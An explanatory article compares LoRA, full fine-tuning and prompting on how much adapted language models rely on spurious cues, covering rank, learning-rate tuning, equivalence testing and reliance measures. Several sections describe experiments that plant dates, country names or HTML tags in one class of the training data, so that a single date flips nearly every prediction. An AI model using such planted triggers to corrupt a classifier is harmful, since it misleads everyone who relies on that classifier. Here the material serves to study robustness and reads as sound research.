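# Do LoRA, full fine-tuning and prompting make a model rely on different features?

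## Three ways to adapt a model, and how reliance is measured

A large language model begins as a general predictor of text. Engineers have three common ways to adapt it to a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Full fine-tuning continues the training on examples of the task and lets every weight in the network change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains on the same kind of examples but keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. Prompting also leaves the weights unchanged and changes only what the model receives along with the input. The methods can differ by factors of thousands in how many numbers they train. They often reach similar accuracy, but the adapted models may still rely on different features of the input.

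Suppose the negative reviews in a training set came from a web archive that stamped each page with a date, while the positive ones came from somewhere else. A string such as 2014-09-25 would then predict the label almost perfectly. The date is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no part in the task, and so fails when the data change. The opinion expressed in the review is a core feature because it bears on the task itself. A classifier could use either or both. Its reliance on a feature is how much its output depends on that feature, which can be tested by changing the feature and observing the output. If deleting only the date from a negative review changes the prediction to positive, the classifier was relying on the date.

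In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) planted dates of this kind in one class of several datasets to test how LoRA would respond. They give leftover markup and metadata as examples of similar cues that occur by accident. They formally define a token as spurious for a label if seeing it leaves far less uncertainty about the label than seeing other tokens does. The word "dreadful" would also fit this definition. They acknowledge that some such associations carry meaning, so someone still has to define the task before calling a cue spurious.

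### Changing the weights

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that each turn one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning takes a matrix W from the base model (the pretrained model before anyone adapts it to the task) and replaces it with W' = W + ΔW, where the weight change ΔW is learned in training and can take any value. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *LoRA* that each new task therefore requires storing a full new set of weights, which for GPT-3 is 175 billion.

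Their alternative restricts the weight change to a product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training adjusts only A and B, and the constant α scales the update. The rank, r, is the number of independent directions in which the update can change the matrix. Each row of A forms one weighted sum of the incoming numbers, and the matching column of B sets how much of that sum is added to each output number. At rank 1 there is only one weighted sum, so two inputs with the same sum get the same addition, however else they differ.

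A matrix of 4096 by 4096 has 16,777,216 entries, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. At rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives these sizes as its example. The share can be far smaller over a whole model, because LoRA doesn't have to adapt every matrix. In most of their experiments, Hu and colleagues adapted only two of the matrices in each attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. After training, users can add BA to W and run the result as an ordinary model.

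Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. The training signal reaches A through B, so A gets no signal while B is zero, and the first step changes only B. The update can then respond only to the few input directions set by A's random starting values. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, describe this start as the tip of a cone of reachable weights, from which the first steps miss directions that the method reaches later. For the matrix above at rank 8, about half of the directions are out of reach at first, according to their formulas. They also prove that LoRA cannot reach an update of rank above 2r from any starting values that leave the base model unchanged.

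LoRA's restriction on updates loosens as the rank grows. Hu and colleagues note that LoRA roughly recovers the expressiveness of full fine-tuning when it is applied to every matrix at a high enough rank. Which of the possible updates training finds depends on the data and on settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step). The learning rate alone can make two methods look different.

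### Changing the input

In the simplest form of prompting, called in-context learning, a user writes an instruction, a few worked examples or both before the input, and the model continues the text. This involves no training, and removing the prompt restores the base model exactly. Li and Liang (2021) noted in *Prefix-Tuning* that the examples have to fit into the text a model can take in at once (2,048 tokens for GPT-3), so a large training set will not fit.

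A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors placed before the vectors that represent the input tokens. Training sets the soft prompt's values while the model's weights stay frozen, and its vectors need not match any real word. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, report that a five-vector soft prompt for T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights, has 20,480 trained numbers. With 100 vectors, soft prompting matched full fine-tuning of that model on a standard set of language tasks, but it lagged behind in smaller models. Prefix tuning, Li and Liang's method, inserts trained vectors at every layer of the network instead of only at the input.

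Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) observe in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a soft prompt can imitate any written prompt by copying its word vectors, and a prefix can imitate any soft prompt, but a written prompt can't imitate every soft prompt, nor a soft prompt every prefix. When they gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt, they got 24,426 different completions. They found 46,812 by varying a single soft vector instead, without exhausting the possibilities.

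All three share a limit, though, and it bears directly on reliance. In an attention layer, each position in the text gathers information from the other positions in proportion to a set of weights that add up to one. Petrov and colleagues worked out what a prefix does to those weights. Write A_ij for the weight that position i gives to token j of the input, and a for the weight it gives to the prefix. Then

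new A_ij = (1 − a) × old A_ij

for every token j alike. Imagine a review in which some position gives a weight of 0.6 to the date, 0.3 to the word "dull" and 0.1 to everything else. A prefix that draws half of the attention leaves 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the date still counts for twice as much as "dull". What the layer passes on is its old output, scaled down, plus a contribution from the prefix. With a prefix of one vector, that contribution always points in the same direction, whatever the review says. Full fine-tuning can alter the matrices that produce the attention weights, and so can LoRA within its rank. Either could put "dull" ahead of the date.

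To test this consequence, Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer toy transformer to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy, then adapted it to sort them into descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy and prefix tuning 0%. When they pretrained a model on a mixture of four tasks, a prefix could make it perform any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper toy model, a prefix could even combine two known tasks, adding one to each digit and sorting the result (93%), but it could not teach the model to count repeated digits (1%).

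The formula holds for a single layer whose inputs stay the same, but it is a much weaker guide to a model with dozens of layers. In a deep network, the prefix changes the first layer's output, and so what the second layer attends to. In the simplified two-layer case that Petrov and colleagues analyse, one of the new terms depends only on the token receiving attention. A prefix could therefore make dates in general more or less prominent from the second layer on, although it still cannot produce every pattern that changing the weights can. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly change attention patterns in large language models, and that longer prefixes change them more.

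Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, used probability theory to find a similar limit. They treat a prompt as evidence about which pretraining task the model now faces. They pretrained small networks on sequences of flips from coins of every possible bias. To adapt a network to one coin with a bias of 0.2, a soft prompt of six vectors was enough for optimal predictions, and it beat the best written prompt of six flips. When the target was a mixture of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, soft prompts improved the predictions but never made them optimal, whereas training the weights could. The explanation is that evidence accumulates in favour of one coin, so a prompt cannot leave exactly two coins as possibilities.

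Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that when a written prompt is much longer than its task, the model will, with high probability, give the same answer to every query that has the same length and the same last token. In this extreme case, the model relies on almost nothing in the input. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) point out in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* that soft prompts and prefixes typically do not directly adapt a transformer's feed-forward layers. These layers process each position separately, and many researchers suspect that they store facts.

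Hu and colleagues ran versions of all five methods on GPT-3 with MultiNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The last column applies Petrov and colleagues' result on attention.

| Method | What training changes | Numbers trained | MultiNLI accuracy | Can reorder attention within one layer, given the same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | every weight | 175 billion | 89.5% | yes |
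| LoRA | A and B | 4.7 million | 91.7% | yes, within its rank |
| Prefix tuning | vectors at every layer | 20.2 million | 89.5% | no |
| Soft prompt | vectors at the input | 3.2 million | 88.6% | no |
| Written prompt, six examples | nothing | 0 | 40.6% | no |

The four trained methods score within about three points of one another on accuracy. They used the same base model and task but trained different numbers of parameters. Their accuracy scores don't show which words in the sentences the models relied on. *Beyond LoRA* (Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues, 2026) also calls the existing benchmarks comparing the accuracy of LoRA-type methods and full fine-tuning inconclusive.

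### Three measures of reliance

This example uses the film reviews again, with invented numbers. Two adapted models, P and Q, classify 1,000 test reviews from the same sources as the training data, so most negative reviews have a date and most positive ones do not.

| Group | Reviews | P correct | Q correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, dated | 400 | 364 (91%) | 396 (99%) |
| Negative, undated | 100 | 88 (88%) | 70 (70%) |
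| Positive, undated | 400 | 364 (91%) | 396 (99%) |
| Positive, dated | 100 | 84 (84%) | 38 (38%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

On ordinary test accuracy the two models tie.

The *group gap* is accuracy on the examples where the cue agrees with the label minus accuracy on the examples where it does not. The date agrees with the label in dated negative reviews and undated positive ones. P gets 728 of these 800 reviews right (91%) and 172 of the other 200 (86%), so its gap is 5 points. Q gets 792 of the 800 right (99%) and 108 of the 200 (54%), so its gap is 45 points.

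*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the combination of label and cue where it is least accurate. For both models, that group is the dated positive reviews, on which P scores 84% and Q scores 38%.

The *tagged-clean gap* is a model's accuracy on a test set containing the planted cue minus its accuracy on the same set without it. To measure it, a tester must be able to control the cue. For example, a tester could test both models on 1,000 new reviews, half of them negative and none with dates, then add a date to every negative review and test again. This example assumes that both models keep the rates in the table above.

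| Same 1,000 reviews | P correct | Q correct |
|---|---|---|
| No dates (clean) | 895 | 845 |
| Date on every negative review (tagged) | 910 | 990 |
| Tagged-clean gap | 1.5 points | 14.5 points |

Of the three measures, only the tagged-clean gap isolates the cue, so it comes closest to the definition of reliance. But Q already gets 84.5% right without dates, so its gap could not exceed 15.5 points however much it relied on them. The sign of the gap also depends on which reviews the tester tags. If every review had a date, including the positive ones, Q would fall to 685 correct and its gap would be minus 16 points. Two papers that report this kind of gap may have tagged their test sets differently.

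The other two measures work with cues that nobody can cleanly add or remove, such as writing style, but they don't separate reliance on a cue from the difficulty of the examples. Undated negative reviews might be harder, perhaps because they contain more sarcasm, in which case even a model that ignored dates would show a group gap. Worst-group accuracy also falls when a model performs poorly overall, and it is often computed from few examples. With 100 reviews in the group, Q's 38% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

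### Taking a weight change apart

Counting errors can show that a model relies on a cue, but not where in the weights that reliance is located. To look for the location, researchers decompose the weight change ΔW using singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a strength called the singular value, and outputs the result along one direction. The input directions of different pieces are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions. The rank of the matrix is the number of pieces with a singular value above zero, so a rank-8 LoRA update has at most eight.

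Let the input be just two numbers, the first for the presence of a date and the second for a negative opinion, and suppose full fine-tuning arrived at this weight change:

```
[ 3  1 ]   [ 2  2 ]   [  1  -1 ]
[ 1  3 ] = [ 2  2 ] + [ -1   1 ]
```

The first piece on the right has a singular value of 4 and responds to the sum of the two inputs. The second has a singular value of 2 and responds to their difference. The full matrix maps a date alone, (1, 0), to (3, 1) and a negative opinion alone, (0, 1), to (1, 3), so later layers can distinguish them. If we keep only the first piece, which is the closest rank-1 matrix to the full one, both inputs map to (2, 2) and later layers can no longer distinguish them.

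LoRA at rank 1 need not end up there. Its training reduces errors on the task rather than copying full fine-tuning, so it could use its single direction for the opinion and ignore the date, or do the opposite.

Hu and colleagues applied the decomposition to a rank-4 LoRA update in the 48th of GPT-3's 96 layers. They measured how much of the original matrix W lay along the update's four directions and got 0.32, compared with 0.02 for four random directions and 21.67 for W's own four strongest. The update itself had a size of 6.91 on the same scale, which gives an amplification factor of about 21.5 (6.91 divided by 0.32). They concluded that LoRA amplifies features that the base model had learned but did not emphasise. That is a fair reading, since 0.32 is well above the random value, but it is also so far below 21.67 that LoRA was working in directions the base model barely used. The amplification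 factor drops to about 1.9 at rank 64. The analysis did not include a fully fine-tuned model, so it cannot show that LoRA differs from full fine-tuning in this respect.

### Two opposed hypotheses

There are reasons to expect a difference between the methods, and they pull in opposite directions.

One hypothesis, which may be called the limited-room hypothesis, is that a low-rank update can learn a simple cue such as a date stamp but has no room for opinions. A date stamp looks much the same wherever it occurs, so a single direction in the weights may be enough to connect it to the label, whereas opinions come in thousands of wordings, some of them ironic. If the hypothesis is right, LoRA at low rank should rely on spurious cues more than full fine-tuning does, and the difference should shrink as the rank rises. Hu and colleagues themselves do not expect a small rank to work for every task,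 and give the example of adapting a model to a language other than the one it was pretrained on. Sekhsaria and colleagues argue outright that LoRA and its relatives push a model towards shortcuts. However, ordinary tasks seem to need very little room. On MultiNLI, GPT-3 with LoRA scored 91.3% at rank 1 and 91.4% at rank 64. A pretrained model presumably represents opinions well already, so using them to predict the label could also take a single direction.

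The retained-features hypothesis starts from that last point. Pretraining has given the base model good features for opinion but is unlikely to have linked dates with dislike. A method that can change the base model only slightly should keep using its existing features, while full fine-tuning can build a detector for whatever predicts the label. The hypothesis therefore predicts that LoRA should rely on the cue less than full fine-tuning does, and that methods that leave the weights frozen should rely on it less still. Li and Liang found that prefix tuning performed better than full fine-tuning on topics absent from the training data, and Lester and colleagues found the same for soft prompts when the test data came from a different domain. Neither study isolated a known cue, so the better performance could have other causes.

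The second hypothesis has a weakness, because a base model can also recognize dates. If pretraining already supplied the cue as a feature, staying close to the base model doesn't protect against relying on it, and a very small update could tie it to the label. Both hypotheses therefore depend partly on how readily the base model represents the cue compared with the core feature before adaptation, a factor missing from both.

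## How the learning rate can decide the comparison

Both hypotheses predict a difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning, but a poorly chosen learning rate for one method can also produce one. In an experiment from October 2026, it produced a difference in accuracy, which is easier to measure than reliance.

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained models to label a user's prompt as safe or unsafe. They used an encoder and a decoder from the Ettin family, each with about 400 million weights. In the encoder, every position can draw on the whole text. The decoder processes text from left to right and can generate it. Every run went through the same 29,095 examples once, in 1,818 steps. Full fine-tuning trained 396 million weights and LoRA, at rank 16, trained about 8 million. The main comparison used the encoder, with 15 seeds per method.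 A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples.

The learning rates came from earlier work: 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. At these rates full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%. (The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe ones.)

### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test can show that a difference of zero is implausible. If it doesn't, the methods may be alike, or the data may be too noisy to tell. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) illustrates this with the heart rates of two small groups. The difference is not significant (p = 0.28), yet the data cannot rule out a gap of more than three beats per minute, the smallest difference that would matter in the example.

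An equivalence test can rule out such a gap. Researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider negligible, and then test whether they can reject both a true difference above the margin and one below its negative. At the usual 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. Alderete and colleagues followed the version that Lakens (2017) set out in *Equivalence Tests*. Before any run, they fixed the margin at ±2 percentage points, about twice the standard error of a single run on their 1,709 test prompts.

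Full fine-tuning led by 2.06 points, with a 90% interval from 1.17 to 2.95. The interval excludes zero, so full fine-tuning would count as better under an ordinary significance test. It also includes the 2-point margin, so the equivalence test was inconclusive.

The researchers then trained the encoder at six learning rates per method, with five seeds at each, and scored the results on validation examples separate from the test set.

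| Learning rate, as a multiple of the original | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| 1/4 | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| 1/2 | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| 1 | 83.6% | 86.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.5% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 83.2% |

LoRA and full fine-tuning both did best at a quarter of their original learning rates, but the reduction improved LoRA by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning by only 0.2.

With each method at its own best learning rate, and again with 15 seeds, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. The difference (full fine-tuning minus LoRA) was now -0.37 points, with a 90% interval from -0.75 to 0.00. That interval is well inside the margin, so the result changed from inconclusive to equivalent. The standard deviation across LoRA's seeds fell from 1.99 to 0.65 points.

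Full fine-tuning scored 0.56 points lower on the test set at its selected rate than at its original rate. But even its original score of 84.63% is only 0.18 points above the tuned LoRA, which is smaller than the original gap. A more serious limit is that the search covered only the encoder. On the decoder, full fine-tuning led by 2.75 or 2.65 points at the original rates, depending on the form of the answer. Halving LoRA's rate for the form with the 2.65-point gap raised its accuracy by 1.67 points, but nobody retuned full fine-tuning there.

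### Why LoRA needs a different rate

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, explain the difference by estimating how much one training step changes a layer's output. If the output barely changes, the model learns slowly, and if it changes too much, training becomes unstable. For this estimate, they simplify the usual training algorithm so that each step raises or lowers every trained parameter by the learning rate, η.

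Each output of a matrix with n inputs is a weighted sum of n numbers. A full fine-tuning step with learning rate η shifts all n weights in directions whose effects add up, so the output moves by about ηn. To keep that movement steady as models get wider, η has to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

In LoRA the change passes through two matrices. A step in A moves each of its r weighted sums by about ηn. B starts at zero, so its entries are only about η in size after the first step. The output adds up r products of these two quantities and multiplies the total by the scaling factor, written here as s (the α/r of the earlier formula). The movement is about

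s × r × η × ηn = s r n η²

and holding it steady requires η to be proportional to 1/√(s r n). There is a second term, from B's movement alone, but it doesn't dominate at this rate.

| Method | Scaling factor s | Best learning rate is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | none | 1/n |
| LoRA, A random and B zero | 1 | 1/√(nr) |
| LoRA, A random and B zero | 1/r | 1/√n |
| LoRA, B random and A zero | 1 | 1/n |

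With s fixed at 1, quadrupling the rank halves the best learning rate. With s equal to 1/r, the best rate doesn't depend on rank. Raising the rank while keeping both s and η fixed therefore also moves LoRA away from its best learning rate, so a trend with rank may partly reflect how well the learning rate was tuned. This could apply to the rank trend reported for subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's hidden preferences from training data.

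Chen and colleagues' tests of the rules included five language and image models. The best learning rates generally followed the predicted pattern. When B started with random values and A at zero, LoRA's best rate also matched full fine-tuning's in most models, although full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large worked slightly better at a lower rate. The rules leave out constant factors, so they predict how the best rate changes but not its value.

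Practitioners use a rule of thumb to set the learning rate. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports sweeps over 14 Llama and Qwen models in which LoRA's best rate was about 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning, whatever the model's width. A constant ratio does not fit the theory well, since the table implies that the ratio should grow with √n. Thinking Machines says it has no adequate explanation.

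It is also unsafe to copy a factor of ten from one set-up to another. Alderete and colleagues used it with a scaling factor of 16, whereas the settings in *LoRA Without Regret* would give a scaling factor of 2 at the same rank. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the learning rate should be about 2.8 times lower when the scaling factor is eight times as large. This may partly explain why LoRA's original rate was too high.

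In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), Lee, Ko and colleagues examined 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. They then compared plain LoRA with several variants, including PiSSA, which starts A and B from the strongest pieces of the original matrix. On mathematics problems with the model Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA scored 13.7% and LoRA 9.1% at a learning rate of 0.00002, but at 0.0011 LoRA scored 19.8% and PiSSA 15.5%. With each method at its own best rate, the scores were 20.7% and 20.5%. Lee and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, but the same kind of reversal could affect any comparison at one fixed rate.

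### The form of the answer

Alderete and colleagues also varied the form of output the model was trained to produce, which they call task format. In the first, a new output layer chooses between two classes. In the second, the model generates the word "safe" or "unsafe". In the third, it generates that word followed by a one-sentence reason. They expected LoRA to fall further behind as the output became more demanding.

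That did not happen. Replacing the output layer with a generated word changed the gap between the methods by only 0.10 points. Adding the reason raised LoRA's accuracy by 4.00 points and full fine-tuning's by 1.27, bringing them to 82.7% and 82.6%, with nine seeds each. The model generates the reason after the verdict, so any benefit to accuracy must come from training with the reason, not from generating it in use.

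To find the source of the gain, the researchers retrained LoRA with other text in place of the reason. A fixed sentence of similar length gave no benefit, so the extra length cannot explain the gain. Reasons taken from other prompts with the same label kept 60% of the gain, and reasons taken regardless of label kept 42%, so some of the gain depends on what the reason says about the particular prompt.

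The learning rate also affects how much training with reasons appears to help. At half the original rate, LoRA without reasons scored 80.4% instead of 78.7%, which cuts the apparent gain from 4.00 to 2.33 points. The researchers did not retrain the version with reasons at a lower rate, so we don't know how large the gain would be if both models were well tuned.

### Equal accuracy does not prove equal reliance

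The equivalence result concerns only accuracy, and the invented models P and Q had equal accuracy even though they relied on dates differently. Real models can differ in this way even when the same method produced them. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task from the LoRA experiments on GPT-3. The runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary examples. The researchers also tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some runs evidently made much more use of word order than others, a difference that could not be detected from their accuracy on ordinary examples.

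Alderete and colleagues rewrote every test prompt in capitals, which changes the letters' form but not the request. This was the closest they came to measuring reliance on a known spurious cue. On the encoder, LoRA lost 13.5 points and full fine-tuning lost 9.4. On the decoder with an output layer, LoRA lost 17.5 and full fine-tuning lost 23.1. Which method depended more on ordinary capitalisation therefore varied with the architecture. These tests used only the original learning rates, and the researchers kept no trained weights, so it isn't possible to check whether tuning the rates would have removed the differences.

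A measure of this kind may also need more seeds than accuracy does. Another of the paper's test sets contains harmless prompts that look harmful. The encoder wrongly flagged 37.9% of them after LoRA and 27.1% after full fine-tuning, but the standard deviations across seeds were 19.6 and 8.8 points. Even with 15 seeds per method, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, roughly half the 10.8-point difference.

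The learning rate can also directly affect which features a model relies on. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on data with spurious cues, such as the colour of a digit. Higher learning rates made the classifiers rely more on the core feature, up to the point where training broke down.

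The proposed explanation is that networks tend to learn the easy cue first, and a high learning rate then makes their outputs grow quickly. The network becomes very confident, even on examples where the cue is misleading. Suppose the cue misleads on 10% of the training examples and the network follows it everywhere. If its score for the class it picks exceeds the other class's score by 1, the standard training loss is 1.31 on a wrong answer and 0.31 on a right one, and the misleading examples supply about 32% of the total. If the difference in scores is 5, the losses are 5.01 and 0.007, and the misleading examples supply about 99% of the total, so training pushes the network strongly away from the cue.

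The result from Barsbey and colleagues means that a badly chosen learning rate could distort a comparison of reliance as well as accuracy. It also means that choosing each method's rate for the best ordinary accuracy may not make reliance comparable. The result does not show that LoRA relies less on spurious cues because it uses higher learning rates. Barsbey and colleagues did not study LoRA, and its rate applies to A and B rather than to the weights themselves.

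A fair comparison has to match at least five things:

- Learning rate: an equally thorough search should choose each method's own best rate, using examples outside the test set.
- Training steps: LoRA's updates have more effect as B grows, and Thinking Machines suggests about 15 times full fine-tuning's rate for short runs instead of 10. Training length also needs checking in the planted-date experiments of Sekhsaria and colleagues.
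- In-distribution accuracy: a model that has learned the task less well can look more reliant on a cue when it simply makes more mistakes.
- Number of seeds: both methods need the same number, and enough for the spread in the reliance measure.
- Output format: both models should produce the same kind of answer, after training on the same kind of target.

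## Tokens planted in one class of the training data

Sekhsaria and colleagues inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into some examples from one class of a dataset, such as the positive film reviews. They trained a model on this data with LoRA, then tested it on clean examples and on the same examples with tokens inserted as in training. One of them, Mateos Salles, later expanded the work into an undergraduate thesis, *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (2026). It adds a theory of the results, tests on images and in-context learning, and a few runs with full fine-tuning, which the original paper lacked.

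The experiments used six pretrained models: two Snowflake Arctic models (22 million and 335 million weights), two of Apple's OpenELM models (270 million and 3 billion) and two of Meta's Llama 3 models (3 billion and 8 billion). The four datasets were IMDB (film reviews in two classes), Financial Classification (three classes), CommonSenseQA (five classes) and Bias in Bios (biographies from 28 occupations). The LoRA ranks were 1, 16, 32 and 64. Models with under a billion weights trained for 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, whatever the rank.

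Light injection adds one token to each chosen example. Aggressive injection adds tokens equal to 10% of the example's original length, which gave one short IMDB review 14 dates. In most comparisons, the researchers added tokens to half of the examples in one class and to none in the other classes. The dates usually differed from one review to the next, so a model had to learn to recognise dates in general. The effect persisted when the researchers drew from a pool of only 100 dates, 50 dates or a single date.

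### A single date can control the output

In the simplest experiment, the researchers added one date to every training review in one class. After training the model with LoRA at rank 64, they put a date in all 25,000 test reviews, both positive and negative, and counted the predictions.

| Training data | Predicted negative | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| A date in every negative review | 24,686 | 314 |
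| A date in every positive review | 512 | 24,488 |

Half of the IMDB test reviews, 12,500, are positive. When the training data paired dates with negative reviews, the model classified at most 314 of these positive reviews correctly, so it got at least 97.5% of them wrong. When a date was present, the opinion in the review had almost no effect on the model's prediction.

However, the cue was easy to learn, because the presence or absence of a date predicted the label of every training example. The model could reach a low training loss without using the rest of the review text. The experiment did not include a fully fine-tuned model, which might well have done the same.

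Sekhsaria and colleagues also looked for signs of the cue in the entropy of the model's attention, which is low when attention is concentrated on a few tokens. In one attention head of the smallest model, the entropy was about 6.90 for a dated review and 7.60 for an undated one. They suggest suspecting a planted cue when one class's entropy is below 95% of the other's. However, the comparisons they print all use the same two reviews, and the undated one is much longer, which tends to raise entropy by itself. Comparing one review with and without its dates would have been a better test.

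### More rank can raise the gap or lower it

With light injection in half of one class, the smallest model's accuracy on tagged IMDB reviews improved as the LoRA rank rose, while its accuracy on clean ones stayed roughly flat, so the gap between the two grew. With aggressive injection, the gap instead fell from 20.14 points at rank 1 to 6.97 at rank 64.

Mateos Salles gives fuller figures for the 335-million-weight Arctic model on IMDB. The gaps are in percentage points.

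| Rank | Light, dates | Light, countries | Light, HTML | Aggressive, dates | Aggressive, countries | Aggressive, HTML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.21 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 11.54 | 8.25 | 9.91 |
| 16 | 4.07 | 2.07 | 1.79 | 4.58 | 4.40 | 4.72 |
| 32 | 3.82 | 2.91 | 2.45 | 4.25 | 4.16 | 4.54 |
| 64 | 3.62 | 3.00 | 2.84 | 3.95 | 3.92 | 4.26 |

Under light injection, the gap rose with rank for country names and HTML tags but fell slightly for dates. Under aggressive injection, it fell for all three. Putting the tokens at the beginning, at the end or in random places made a difference of at most 0.21 points.

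The aggressive trend is less regular on the other datasets. Between rank 1 and rank 64, the gap fell in 14 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. It fell for all six models on IMDB but for only one of the four tested on Bias in Bios.

### The projection theory

Mateos Salles explains the two trends with a simplified model of LoRA. A frozen language model turns a text x into a list of d numbers, φ(x). A classifier has a vector w_y for each class y and chooses the class with the highest score ⟨w_y, φ(x)⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. Training changes each w_y, and LoRA confines that change to a subspace of r dimensions.

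A planted token is assumed to shift the representation in the same way in every text:

φ(tagged x) = φ(x) + βψ

Here ψ is the token's direction and β is the strength of the injection, so the token adds β⟨w_y, ψ⟩ to the score of class y regardless of the review's content. Suppose that after training, a date raises the positive score by 5 and doesn't change the negative score. Adding a date to a review whose negative score was ahead by 2 then puts the positive score ahead by 3. The date flips every prediction where the negative score was ahead by less than 5.

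The classifier could instead learn a task direction u, which stands for the opinion. For any direction v of length 1, the theory measures how much of it an adapter of rank r can express:

a_v(r) = ‖P_r v‖

P_r projects v onto the adapter's subspace, and the bars give the length of that projection. For example, suppose a space has four coordinates and an adapter of rank r can use the first r of them. If ψ lies along the first coordinate, a_ψ is 1 at every rank, so rank 1 is enough for the token. If u is spread evenly over the other three, a_u is 0 at rank 1, 0.58 at rank 2, 0.82 at rank 3 and 1 at rank 4, so the task needs a higher rank.

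The theory then compares how strongly training pushes in each direction. The push towards the token grows with β and with p, the share of training examples that contain it. The ratio of the task's push to the token's is roughly

a_u(r) / (β p a_ψ(1))

and it increases with rank. In the aggressive regime, the model learns the token quickly, after which the tagged examples cause little further loss. The remaining errors push it towards the opinion, and a higher rank lets it learn more of that. In the light regime, the theory holds that the token alone is enough to bring the training loss close to its minimum. Little is left to push the model towards the task, so extra rank produces a cleaner version of the shortcut.

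Mateos Salles does not present this as a proof. The theory assumes that the token's shift is the same in every text, that its training signal lies almost entirely along one direction, and that the task's signal needs several. It also assumes that the original classifier ignores the token. Mateos Salles supports this last assumption by noting that single tokens rarely predict the label in the clean datasets, but this is a fact about the data, not the pretrained model. The thesis does not measure ψ, u or their projections in a trained network.

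The account of light injection also conflicts with the experiments. It assumes that the planted token is enough to classify the reviews. That was true in the experiment where every review of one class had a date, but not in the comparisons where only half did. If half of the positive reviews have a date, a classifier that uses only dates can get 75% of the training examples right, and its average loss can fall from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.477 at best. Only the opinions in the reviews can remove the remaining loss, whether a dated review has one date or fourteen.

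The argument also has internal difficulties. If rank 1 already captures ψ, extra rank should not make the shortcut cleaner. Light and aggressive injection tagged the same share of examples and differ only in β, so the ratio above actually favours the task more under light injection.

In this simplified model, the rank also limits capacity less than it appears to. The change to each class vector is a product U_y v_y, where U_y has r columns and v_y has r entries. At rank 1, training can set the single column of U_y to any vector, including one that combines all the parts of the task. The rank restricts the classifier only if something fixes the subspace spanned by U_y's columns in advance. In a real network, LoRA changes whole matrices, and the rank limits how many directions can change at once. The theory would need to model those matrices to show that opinions require more than one direction.

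### Why poor task learning inflates the gap

The gaps themselves need care. The tagged test sets copied the arrangement of the training data, so when half of one class had tokens in training, half of that class had them in the test. In a balanced test with two classes, that is a quarter of all the examples. The model gives the same answers on the other three quarters in both tests, so they cancel out. Write t for its accuracy on that quarter with the tokens and c for its accuracy on the same examples without them. Then

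gap = 0.25(t − c)

If the model classifies every tagged example correctly, t is 1 and the gap becomes

gap = 0.25(1 − c)

Because the examples are chosen at random, c is close to the model's clean recall on that class, which is the share of the class it identifies when no token is present.

Two models that label every dated review positive can have different gaps. The gap would be 2.5 points for a model that correctly labels 90% of the positive reviews without dates, and 20 points for one that correctly labels only 20% of them. Adding a date to a negative review would make either model label it positive, so the date fully determines both models' labels when it is present. Their gaps differ only because of their accuracy on positive reviews without dates.

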